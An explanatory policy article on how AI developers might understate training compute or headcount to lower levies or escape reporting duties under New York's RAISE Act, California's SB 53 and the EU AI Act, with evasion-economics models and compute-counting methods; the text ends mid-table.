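# Misreporting of Compute or Headcount to Lower Levies on AI Developers, and the Rules Against It

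## Levies and reporting duties that depend on compute or headcount

AI developers now face laws whose demands grow with the size of the company or its models. A few of these laws make developers pay a levy, and many more require them to publish or report information. To decide which developers a law covers, and sometimes how much each one owes, the authority needs to know a developer's compute use, revenue or headcount. The developer usually supplies that figure itself, and a lower figure usually means a smaller bill or fewer duties. Levies on AI developers are so new that companies have had little chance to game them. Most of the evidence on understated figures therefore comes from older schemes where governments know the problem well, namely payroll taxes, unemployment insurance, pension insurance, bank supervision and emissions reporting.

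Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten. A leading AI chip of 2023 did roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 chips running nonstop would need just under twelve days. Running a finished model also takes compute, but providers usually bill customers for it by the token, a small unit of text or other data (often a short word or a piece of a longer one).

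Headcount is the number of people who count for a levy or rule, whether employees or, in pension insurance, members of a scheme. A levy is any compulsory payment, whether the law calls it a tax, supervisory fee, insurance premium, contribution or something else. The levy base is the quantity the authority uses to calculate the payment. For example, a levy of one cent per thousand tokens would have tokens as its base. A threshold is a level above which a duty or charge begins. A rule can have a threshold without a base, such as a duty to report accidents that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

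Suppose a rule applies from 10^26 operations and a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26. If it reports 0.9 × 10^26, that is misreporting, because the figure is false under the rule. If it splits the work between two companies, and the rule lets each count only its own part, that is avoidance, because both figures may be correct while the activity the rule was meant to cover goes unrecorded. If it trains a smaller model instead, the lower figure reflects a real reduction in compute.

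The payer supplies the figure mostly because nobody else has all the data in one place. Training takes weeks or months on chips that the developer owns or rents, and the developer keeps the records on its own systems. In New York, whose law the next paragraphs describe, the developer also makes the first judgment on whether the law applies to it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. In StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, complains that much of what regulators know about AI risk comes from what companies volunteer or from employees who speak up. Snyder was talking about safety information, but regulators depend on companies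 for compute figures in the same way.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combines a compute threshold with a levy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), will run it.

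The bill text on the New York State Senate website classifies developers first by compute and then by revenue. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, for general output, adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, though adding up those operations is harder than the definition suggests. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to, including a company that intends to use that much compute in a run already under way. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it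 controls, or that share a controlling owner with it.

A company must meet both tests to count as large. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that builds products on other firms' models is not a frontier developer, because the definition excludes firms that only use, host or license others' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but sells little is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, send the office regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments (every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule), file a disclosure statement and pay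 towards the office's costs. The Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

New York has already changed its test for size and may change it again. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The amendments replaced that test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). At the end of October 2026, two legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would also cover developers that have spent more than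 $1 billion on their models over three years. According to StateScoop, the bill is meant to close a gap for well-funded companies that have not yet released a product.

Revenue is easier to check than spending on compute, because companies keep accounts for investors, lenders and tax authorities, who all have reasons to want them right. Compute spending is closer to the activity the law covers, but it depends on how a company classifies its own costs. A month of chip rental could be recorded as training, product development or serving customers. The revenue test is therefore less accurate about who is at the frontier, but it uses a figure that is harder to understate. The new bill's sponsors seem to regard the lost accuracy as serious, and they would require a senior officer to certify filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

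### How New York will divide the cost

Under section 1428(4) of the Act, the department assesses large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect operating expenses of administering the Act. A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes, who sponsored the Act in the state Senate, described the office as "funded by fees on developers themselves" and presented this as one of the Act's advances on California's law.

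Under this cost-sharing levy, the authority divides a fixed cost among the payers, so the others must make up whatever one payer saves. Under a fixed-rate tax, the treasury would bear the loss.

But section 1428 contains no formula for dividing the fees. "Pro rata" means "in proportion", and the text doesn't specify the measure, which could be revenue, compute, the number of frontier models, or one equal share per developer. As of early December 2026, DFS does not appear to have published a rule that settles this. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the department assesses the fees and can make regulations after notice and comment, so the method may still come that way. State announcements in September listed a duty to "pay assessments", as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported, and the National Law Review guide from late November mentions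 the payments without a method. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) dates the new office's first full-time hire to September, although other DFS staff were already working on the law.

An invented example shows why the missing formula matters. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report and the only source for the figure. Part of that money is for building IT systems, so the yearly cost that developers share could well differ. Still, take $10.4 million as the cost and imagine four large developers with revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. If the department divides the cost by revenue, developer *i* pays

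share of *i* = total cost × (revenue of *i* ÷ sum of all revenues)

and the largest pays $5.2 million. Now let it report $25 billion instead of $50 billion. The sum of revenues falls from $100 billion to $75 billion, and its share drops to about $3.47 million. It has halved its figure and cut its bill by a third (not by half, because the total shrank too). The other three pay about $1.73 million more between them, though nothing about their own businesses has changed.

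With equal shares, each of the four companies would pay $2.6 million, regardless of its revenue or compute. Companies could then misreport only whether they belong on the list. If DFS instead based the shares on compute, each bill would depend on the figure that outsiders find hardest to check. None of these sums is large for a company with billions in revenue.

The disclosure statement must list the developer's names and addresses, its significant owners, and three contacts, but not its compute or revenue. The office may require further information in the form, so it could add both. Until it does, a developer can file a complete and truthful statement without giving the state either of the two figures that make it a large frontier developer. The section 1428 penalty for false information in the statement also doesn't reach misreported compute, because the statement doesn't have to include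 a compute figure.

### Compute triggers in the European Union and California

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses compute to decide who must report, but not who must pay. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of New York's. The 100,000 chips imagined earlier would reach it in a little over a day. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Staying under 10^25 therefore gives a developer less protection in Europe than staying under 10^26 does in New York, where the number is part of the definition.

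All developers of general-purpose models in the EU must produce some documents, whatever their compute. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* lists copyright policies, summaries of training data and technical documentation. Developers whose models pass the compute threshold must also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, and meet cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties. Of the three regimes, only the EU's has a filing specifically to report that a model has passed a compute threshold. A regulator can compare that filing with other evidence, though the developer still counts the compute.

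California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Like New York's law, it has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and a revenue threshold of $500 million. Davis Polk describes the two compute thresholds as identical. Developers above the compute threshold must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those also above the revenue threshold must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement and does not charge developers for the cost of oversight.

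Because these definitions are copied, a company that has persuaded itself, or its lawyers, that a model falls below 10^26 under one state's law will use the same number in the next state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad, which seems right for the counting of compute. Illinois joins at the start of 2027 with SB 315, which according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* contains similar requirements and adds independent audits. The federal government could still change the state rules. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

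### The levies of 2026

Apart from New York's assessment, the levies that American lawmakers put forward in 2026 are based on quantities other than compute or headcount. In the House of Representatives, H.R. 10044 would charge by tokens or by revenue. A paper from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposes a levy on data-centre receipts. The levy in a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, also of Oregon, is based on electricity, as is a charge that Virginia has already enacted. H.R. 10044 and the Wyden paper both include provisions against avoidance.

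| Measure | Base | Status in December 2026 | Relation to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act assessment | Share of the office's costs, method unpublished | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Compute helps decide who pays; its part in the amount is undecided |
| H.R. 10044 | Tokens or revenue | Bill, not enacted | Tokens follow the use of models; revenue is a stand-in |
| Wyden paper | Data-centre receipts | Proposal | Stand-in, in money |
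| Salinas bill | Electricity | Bill, not enacted | Stand-in, physical |
| Virginia charge | Electricity | Enacted | Stand-in, physical |

None of these bases directly measures compute, meaning the number of operations performed. Tokens come closest, because a model does a definite amount of arithmetic for each token it processes. That amount varies greatly between models, and among models of similar design it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used for each token. A levy per token would therefore charge the same amount per token for a small model and for one that does ten times as much arithmetic. It would also miss most of the compute used in training, unless the law counted the tokens a model reads during training.

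A levy on electricity covers both training and running models. A utility's meter records the electricity used, so this is one of the few bases where someone other than the payer routinely has the figure. But newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, and a data centre also uses electricity for cooling and for work unrelated to AI. Two developers could each perform 10^26 operations and owe quite different amounts because one had more efficient hardware. The bill may also go to whoever runs the building rather than to the developer renting the machines inside it.

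Revenue and receipts are even less direct measures of compute. A developer that trains a very large model and sells nothing uses a lot of compute but has no revenue, a gap that RAISE Act 2.0 is meant to close. A data centre's receipts rise with both its prices and its workload, and a developer that runs its own data centre may have no rental payments to count.

FLOP, the most direct measure of compute, currently governs reporting duties and helps define who must pay in New York. Lawmakers who want to raise money have mostly chosen quantities that someone already bills or meters, which is probably sensible for collection. Misreporting compute in the narrow sense would therefore currently help a developer avoid reporting duties more often than payments.

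H.R. 10044 and the Salinas bill will lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027, and would then need to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, and six more states will have a Democratic governor.

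### Where headcount comes in

No levy aimed specifically at AI developers appears to use headcount as its base, in New York or in any of the proposals above. Headcount would be an odd base, because these companies stand out for how much computing they do per employee. A charge per head would fall more heavily on an ordinary software firm with a large staff than on a developer with a small staff and an enormous training run.

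Other measures depend on headcount. One is the layoff tax, a proposed charge on companies that cut jobs and replace the work with AI. It would be based on the change in headcount, so the authority would need counts from before and after the cuts and a way to decide which departures to include. Bills on layoff reporting would require much the same figures but impose no charge. Employers would have to tell the government how many jobs they had cut and, in some versions, whether AI was the reason. Both kinds of measure affect companies that use AI at least as much as those that develop it.

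Like every other employer, AI developers also pay payroll taxes on their employees' wages. In the United States they pay unemployment insurance contributions too, at a rate that depends partly on how many of their former workers have claimed benefits. A company with a traditional pension plan pays a federal insurance premium for each member of the plan. None of these levies is specific to AI, but all of them have existed for decades, long enough for employers to learn the consequences of underreporting their headcount.

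## When understating a figure pays

Misreporting, avoidance and a real reduction in compute can all save a developer the same sum, but the law responds to each differently.

Suppose developer A uses 40 units of compute in a year (a unit being any fixed number of operations) under a levy of $0.4 million per unit, so it owes $16 million. Declaring 30 units would cut its bill to $12 million. A could misreport by writing 30 on the form while its own logs show 40. If the levy counts only the compute a company runs itself, A could avoid part of the bill by paying an independent lab to do 10 units of the work, and still get the same model, trained with the same 40 units. Or it could actually reduce its use to 30 units by cancelling some experiments.

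To tell the cases apart, suppose an official could see every log and contract. If the official's figure would not be 30, A misreported. If it would be 30, but 40 units of work still went into A's models, A avoided the levy. If only 30 units went in, the reduction was real. This test is harder to apply when the rules are vague. If a levy counts compute used "by or for" a company, for example, A might argue that the outside lab was doing its own research. Sandmo notes in *An Evasive Topic*, a survey of the economics of tax evasion, that taxpayers sometimes bend the rules on avoidance so far that they commit evasion.

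Punishment suits misreporting because the rule already set the right levy and the developer ignored it. A better definition would not stop a company that disregards definitions. A company that avoids a levy has followed the rule as written, so a fine would punish it for something nobody had forbidden. Lawmakers usually change the rule from then on instead, for instance by counting compute that others run for A. They can often see what needs changing because, as Sandmo puts it, an avoider has to report its transactions openly to get the reduction it claims, while an evader tries to hide them. That holds for a tax deduction, which the taxpayer must ask for, but less well for a compute levy, where A leaves the outside lab's work off the form.

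Whether a government should welcome a real reduction depends on what the levy is for. If the aim is to limit electricity use, or the risks from very large models, a drop from 40 units to 30 is the result lawmakers wanted. If the aim is only to raise money, the treasury loses $4 million, and A may have dropped useful work to avoid paying it. For example, if the cancelled experiments would have been worth $3 million to A after all other costs, a $4 million levy on them would lead A to cancel them, and the treasury would collect nothing on them.

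### The standard model of evasion

Economists still start from a 1972 paper by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo, which treats hiding income like buying a risky asset. Reporting income honestly has a known cost, while a taxpayer who hides it pays less if undetected and more if caught.

The model carries over easily to a levy on compute. Let *s* be the levy that A saves by understating, *p* the chance that the authority detects it, and *θ* the penalty as a multiple of the levy. If the authority misses the understatement, A gains *s*. If the authority detects it, A pays *s* after all and *θs* on top, so it is worse off by *θs* than if it had told the truth. On average,

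expected gain = (1 − *p*) × *s* − *p* × *θs* = *s* × [1 − *p*(1 + *θ*)]

Understating pays on average when *p*(1 + *θ*) is below 1, where *p* is the chance of detection and *θ* is the penalty as a share of the unpaid levy. The break-even chance of detection is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + *θ*). It is 50% when the penalty equals the unpaid levy (*θ* = 1) and 83% when the penalty is a fifth of it (*θ* = 0.2). The lower penalty is realistic, because 20% is the ordinary US federal penalty for a negligent or substantial understatement of income tax. The civil fraud penalty is 75%, which gives a break-even chance of 57%.

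When the penalty grows in proportion to the levy, the size of the levy does not affect the break-even chance of being caught. But if the penalty is a fixed sum, as most of New York's are, a larger saving makes understating more worthwhile.

Sandmo's survey includes the tax in the penalty rate, but its main example is equivalent to *θ* = 1 and also gives one half as the audit probability at which understating stops paying. He notes that realistic estimates put the frequency of income-tax audits well below 10%. At 10%, with *θ* = 1, A would gain $3.2 million on average from its $4 million understatement, and the penalty would have to be nine times the unpaid levy to remove the gain. Critics object that the model implies nearly everyone cheats.

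Sandmo replies that people act on the risk they perceive, which surveys suggest may be much higher than the true audit rate, and that the chance of detection depends on the type of income. In most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so an employee who understates a salary is almost certain to be caught, even if audits are rare. Income from capital is easier to hide, though banks and listed companies report much of that too. These points concern individuals paying income tax. A developer's compute figure is currently closer to the income that nobody else reports.

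Audits cost money and higher fines cost the state very little, so a government might be tempted to set *θ* at nine or more and audit rarely. Sandmo quotes Adam Smith's objection that penalties can ruin the people who pay them and so deprive the community of the use of their capital. A penalty of nine times the levy would also hit companies that made a reasonable mistake, since engineers can honestly disagree about which operations belong in the compute count.

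### Where the model's assumptions fail

The break-even formula assumes that A is indifferent to risk, whereas Allingham and Sandmo assumed that taxpayers dislike it. Sandmo shows that a taxpayer's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether hiding a first small amount is worthwhile, only how much the taxpayer then hides. But this result holds only if hiding a small amount brings some gain. A developer that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations gains nothing under New York's threshold by hiding 0.1 × 10^26, because it would still be over the line. It has to hide at least 0.2 × 10^26, and a cautious company might turn down that all-or-nothing bet even if it was favourable on average. Large companies are probably close to neutral about risking a few million dollars, but the finance officer who signs the form may not be.

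The formula also assumes that the chance of detection is the same however much A hides. On that assumption, A does best by hiding either nothing or everything, which can't be right, since an AI developer that declared no compute would attract attention at once. Suppose instead that the chance of detection equals the share of compute hidden, so that hiding 10 of 40 units carries a 25% risk and hiding all 40 makes detection certain. With *θ* = 1, A's expected gain is highest, at $2 million, when it hides 10 units, and falls to zero when it hides 20. With *θ* = 0.2, the best choice is to hide about 17 units. The link between the risk and the amount hidden is invented, but any link of this kind makes moderate understatement the most attractive option, and an authority that looks only for absurdly low figures would miss it.

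The formula also leaves out loss of reputation. If A expects to lose a further *R* in business when it is caught, its expected gain falls by *p* × *R*. In the earlier case, with a 10% chance of detection, *θ* = 1 and an expected gain of $3.2 million, an *R* of $32 million would cancel the gain. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of sales for a company with revenue of $50 billion, so even a mild reaction from customers might deter it more than the penalty does. Sandmo considers two versions of this idea: a stigma that falls only on people who are caught, and a bad conscience that troubles evaders whether or not anyone finds out. Conscience could affect a company through the staff who have to prepare the false figure.

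Volkswagen understated its diesel emissions by putting software in 11 million vehicles that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It gave regulators false or incomplete explanations for the discrepancies. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, the truth came out in August 2015, when an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the software. This case from another industry shows that insiders can end a deception, but also that they can take years to do so.

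Finally, Sandmo points out that the model assumes every understatement the authority discovers leads to a conviction. In practice a court may reject the authority's figure. If the authority finds 60% of understatements but can prove only half of those, the chance of a penalty is 30%. Disputes over compute may well be hard for the authority to win, because the developer's engineers will understand the records better than the officials and the definitions leave room for argument.

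### Who loses when one developer understates

So far A has paid a flat rate per unit, and the treasury has lost what A saved. Under a cost-sharing levy like New York's, the other payers cover A's saving. Suppose four developers share a cost of $40 million in proportion to their compute, a method New York could still choose. A uses 40 units, B 30, C 20 and D 10. If A reports 30 units, the reported total falls from 100 to 90 and the bills change as follows.

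| Developer | True units | Bill if all are honest ($ million) | Bill if A reports 30 units ($ million) | Change ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 16.00 | 13.33 | −2.67 |
| B | 30 | 12.00 | 13.33 | +1.33 |
| C | 20 | 8.00 | 8.89 | +0.89 |
| D | 10 | 4.00 | 4.44 | +0.44 |

Under cost-sharing, A saves $2.67 million and the other three pay it. Under the flat levy of $0.4 million per unit, the same false figure would save A $4 million at the treasury's expense, and B, C and D would pay the same as before. A saves less under cost-sharing because it pays a third of the shortfall it created.

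This effect depends on the payer's size. If one developer accounted for 90 of the 100 units and reported 80, it would save only $0.44 million, and a sole payer would save nothing. A small developer would save nearly as much as under a flat levy. If D reported 5 units instead of 10, it would save $1.89 million, compared with $2 million at the flat rate. New York will probably have few payers, some of them very large, so the largest would gain the least from understating its figure by a given number of units.

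The two levies also give different people a reason to complain. Under the flat levy, only the treasury loses money, though rivals might resent the advantage. Under cost-sharing, B, C and D all pay part of A's bill, while the office running the scheme still collects its full $40 million and has no financial reason to investigate. Good enforcement would therefore depend on the rivals, but they can do little under New York's rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. B could notice that A was missing from the list, but the list need not include the figures behind A's share. The Act also gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so B could only report its suspicion to the state.

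Under cost-sharing, a developer that suspects its rivals of understating has a defensive reason to do the same. If A, B and C understate by a quarter and D reports honestly, D's bill rises from $4 million to about $5.2 million. If all four understate by a quarter, every bill stays the same. A flat levy doesn't create this pressure, because each developer's bill depends only on its own figure.

### What a caught developer would owe

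New York's DIGIT office may impose two charges, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that files a false disclosure statement or fails to file one or pay an assessment on time. One is $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file or fails to correct false information. The other is "an amount equal to the assessments owed". It is unclear from the Act whether the developer pays that amount once or twice. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as recovery of unpaid assessments, which would leave the developer paying only what it already owed. But the Act lists the amount among penalties that are in addition to any other liability, so the office could argue that the developer owes the assessment plus an equal penalty. In the model, *θ* is 0 on the law firm's reading and 1 on the office's possible reading, before adding the daily charge.

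The Attorney General can also sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) notes that the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million. These penalties cover missing or non-compliant documents, unreported safety incidents, breaches of the developer's own safety framework, and false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework. The list does not name false compute figures. The Attorney General would have to argue that a disclosure statement containing a false figure is non-compliant, and could do so only once the statement is required to include compute.

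In the United States, the federal False Claims Act also covers people who knowingly use a false statement to reduce what they owe the government, which lawyers call a reverse false claim. The defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false statement, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The Act excludes statements made under the federal tax code, so it would cover a federal supervisory fee but not a token tax written into that code. New York has a similar statute for debts to the state, which a false figure for the RAISE assessment might breach. A defendant there could argue that the state lost nothing, because under cost-sharing the other developers paid the difference. It is hard to predict whether a court would accept this.

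The next table applies these sanctions to A's saving of $2.67 million, assuming that the daily charge runs for a full year and that the state has required the compute figure.

| What A pays if caught | Penalty on top of the levy ($ million) | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Levy once, plus $1,000 a day | 0.37 | 88% |
| Same, plus the Attorney General's $1 million | 1.37 | 66% |
| Levy twice, plus $1,000 a day | 3.03 | 47% |
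| Three times the levy (false claims) | 5.33 | 33% |

Even the lowest of these is well above the audit rates that Sandmo cites for income tax. The daily charge could also be much smaller than the table assumes, because the Act doesn't say whether the days count from the false filing or from when the office points out the error. If they count from when the office points it out, A could correct its figure the day after a letter arrived and owe almost nothing.

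It is also unknown how often the state will use these powers. National Law Review reports that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers reported that the state might act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to give details.

### Interest and corrected returns

If the authority charges no interest on unpaid levies, understating can be profitable even when detection is certain. If a developer underpays its levy by $4 million and is caught five years later, the $4 million it then owes is worth only about $2.5 million at the time of the underpayment, assuming a cost of capital of 10% a year. Adding a 20% penalty raises that to about $3 million, so the developer still gains. The penalty would have to exceed 61% of the unpaid levy to make understating unprofitable.

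Tax authorities charge interest separately from penalties because a late payer has the use of the money in the meantime. The US federal rate on unpaid tax is three percentage points above a short-term government rate, and five points above it for large corporate underpayments. The RAISE Act's section on assessments doesn't mention interest. The omission hardly matters when payment is a year late, but it would matter if disputes over compute took as long as tax disputes often do.

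Authorities also want payers to correct their own mistakes, and payers will hesitate if the penalty is the same as for being caught. US tax rules generally waive the 20% penalty for a taxpayer that files a corrected return before the tax authority contacts it. Under the federal False Claims Act, a court may reduce triple damages to double for a defendant that reports the facts within 30 days of learning them and cooperates fully, which lowers *θ* from 2 to 1. Such a discount is especially useful for compute, because a developer may discover months later that its engineers left out a set of training runs.

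New York requires developers to renew the disclosure statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. This keeps the current statement up to date, but the Act contains no procedure for reopening the shares of past years. A late correction under a flat levy concerns only the payer and the treasury, but under cost-sharing it changes every developer's bill. If A admits that it used 40 units, it owes another $2.67 million, and B, C and D have overpaid by $1.33 million, $0.89 million and $0.44 million. If the office collects A's money and refunds nobody, it has recovered more than its costs. The simplest solution would be to deduct the overpayments from the other developers' next assessments, and the office has the power to write such a rule.

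### Escaping the rules altogether

The lower levy is the smaller part of what a developer might gain by understating a figure. A developer that falsely reports a figure below a threshold could also escape the publishing and reporting duties that apply above it. *Certified Safe* argues that AI companies may have strong incentives to break the rules and avoid detection, especially as they get closer to building extremely valuable systems. The paper is about a licensing scheme, but its argument applies to any rule that slows a developer down or makes it disclose information.

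The calculation also differs because a developer that is caught must repay the levy but keeps the benefit of a year without oversight. Suppose A values staying outside New York's rules for large developers at $10 million a year, in staff time, legal exposure and secrecy. If the state catches it after a year and imposes the daily charge and one $1 million penalty, A pays about $1.4 million for those breaches and is still about $8.6 million ahead. A would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

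The result depends heavily on how the Attorney General counts violations. A developer that stayed out for a year might have failed to produce a framework, four quarterly summaries and two model reports. If each counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million plus six times $3 million, or $19 million, and A would break even at a detection chance of about 52%. The Act also bars large developers that have not filed and paid from the New York market. Losing that market would cost far more than any of these sums, but the section that contains the ban lists only financial penalties for breaking it.

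In the European Union, a developer could gain from understating its compute only by avoiding regulatory duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for breaking the rules on such models. The fine applies only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* explains that the turnover is that of the whole group, so a developer can't reduce the fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* sets out a separate, lower fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving false answers to national authorities.

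A group with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or €1.5 billion. If escaping the rules were worth €10 million to the group, the maximum fine would cancel the expected gain at a detection chance of about 0.7%. The Commission will not always impose the maximum, since it must consider gravity, duration and proportionality, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But even a tenth of the maximum would cancel the expected gain at a detection chance of about 7%.

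New York may move in the same direction. The pending RAISE Act 2.0 would introduce fines of $3 million a day for safety violations, according to PYMNTS. At that rate, one day of fines would cost A more than it saved in the cost-sharing example, and a full year would cost about $1.1 billion.

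## What counts as compute

Whether a developer has understated its compute depends on the true figure, which is itself an estimate. Engineers rarely have a running total of the operations used to train a model, so they estimate it before or after training, commonly in one of two ways.

### From the chips or from the model

With the hardware method, an engineer multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

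*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the number of seconds they ran, *H* each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* their utilisation, the share of peak speed they reached. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data, for each other, and for someone to restart a failed job.

A training run on 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 3.89 × 10^26 operations at full speed over 90 days (7.776 million seconds). At 40% utilisation it would perform 1.56 × 10^26, well over the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. At 25% it would perform 0.97 × 10^26, just under the threshold. With the same number and type of chips and the same run length, the run crosses the threshold at 25.7% utilisation.

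Both percentages are plausible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for good answers. The worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 50%. For the imagined run, 15% gives 0.58 × 10^26 and 50% gives 1.94 × 10^26. A developer that measured 40% and reported 25% would be misreporting, but it would be harder to accuse one that took 25% from the literature without measuring.

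The word "utilisation" is also ambiguous. It can mean the share of its peak operations that a chip performs, but monitoring software often shows the share of time in which the chip is doing anything at all. That figure can be close to 100% while the chip performs a third of its peak operations. The Commission's formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip) without specifying which is meant. A developer that used the busy time would overstate its compute, to its own disadvantage.

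A chip's peak speed is higher for less precise numbers. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu use a peak of 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1.51 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts equally at any precision, so a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but put the 16-bit peak into the formula would understate its compute by about a third.

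The other method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model needs:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, which makes six in all. A model with one trillion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 1.56 × 10^26 operations. If the developer with 50,000 chips had trained that model, an official who knew its parameter and token counts could see that 25% utilisation was too low.

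The formula works for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one of these, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if we count 37 billion parameters, which is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP if we count all 671 billion, which is six times the threshold.

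The lower figure is correct here, as the hardware method shows. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 hours of training. Even running nonstop at their 8-bit peak, the chips could have performed only 1.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a separate estimate of 2.9 × 10^24. But the Commission offers its formula only for "some dense" language models and defines *P* as the total number of parameters, so the developer of a mixture of experts has to adapt it without official guidance.

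### What the European Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A developer may use either formula, or any other method, as long as the result is in its best judgement accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. It should also record its assumptions.

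That margin matters near a threshold, because a developer could honestly estimate 0.99 × 10^25 for a run that used almost 1.29 × 10^25. The Commission reduces this problem somewhat by expecting developers to notify it once they can foresee that a model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. A developer that notifies must give its figure to two significant digits and explain its method. If a developer decides its model is below the threshold, it sends nothing, so the Commission would not see its estimate or assumptions unless it asked.

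As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission lists exceptions, several of which involve other models that help in training. Developers often use one model to write training text for another (synthetic data), or train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" (distillation). A reward model scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

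| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Included | Included |
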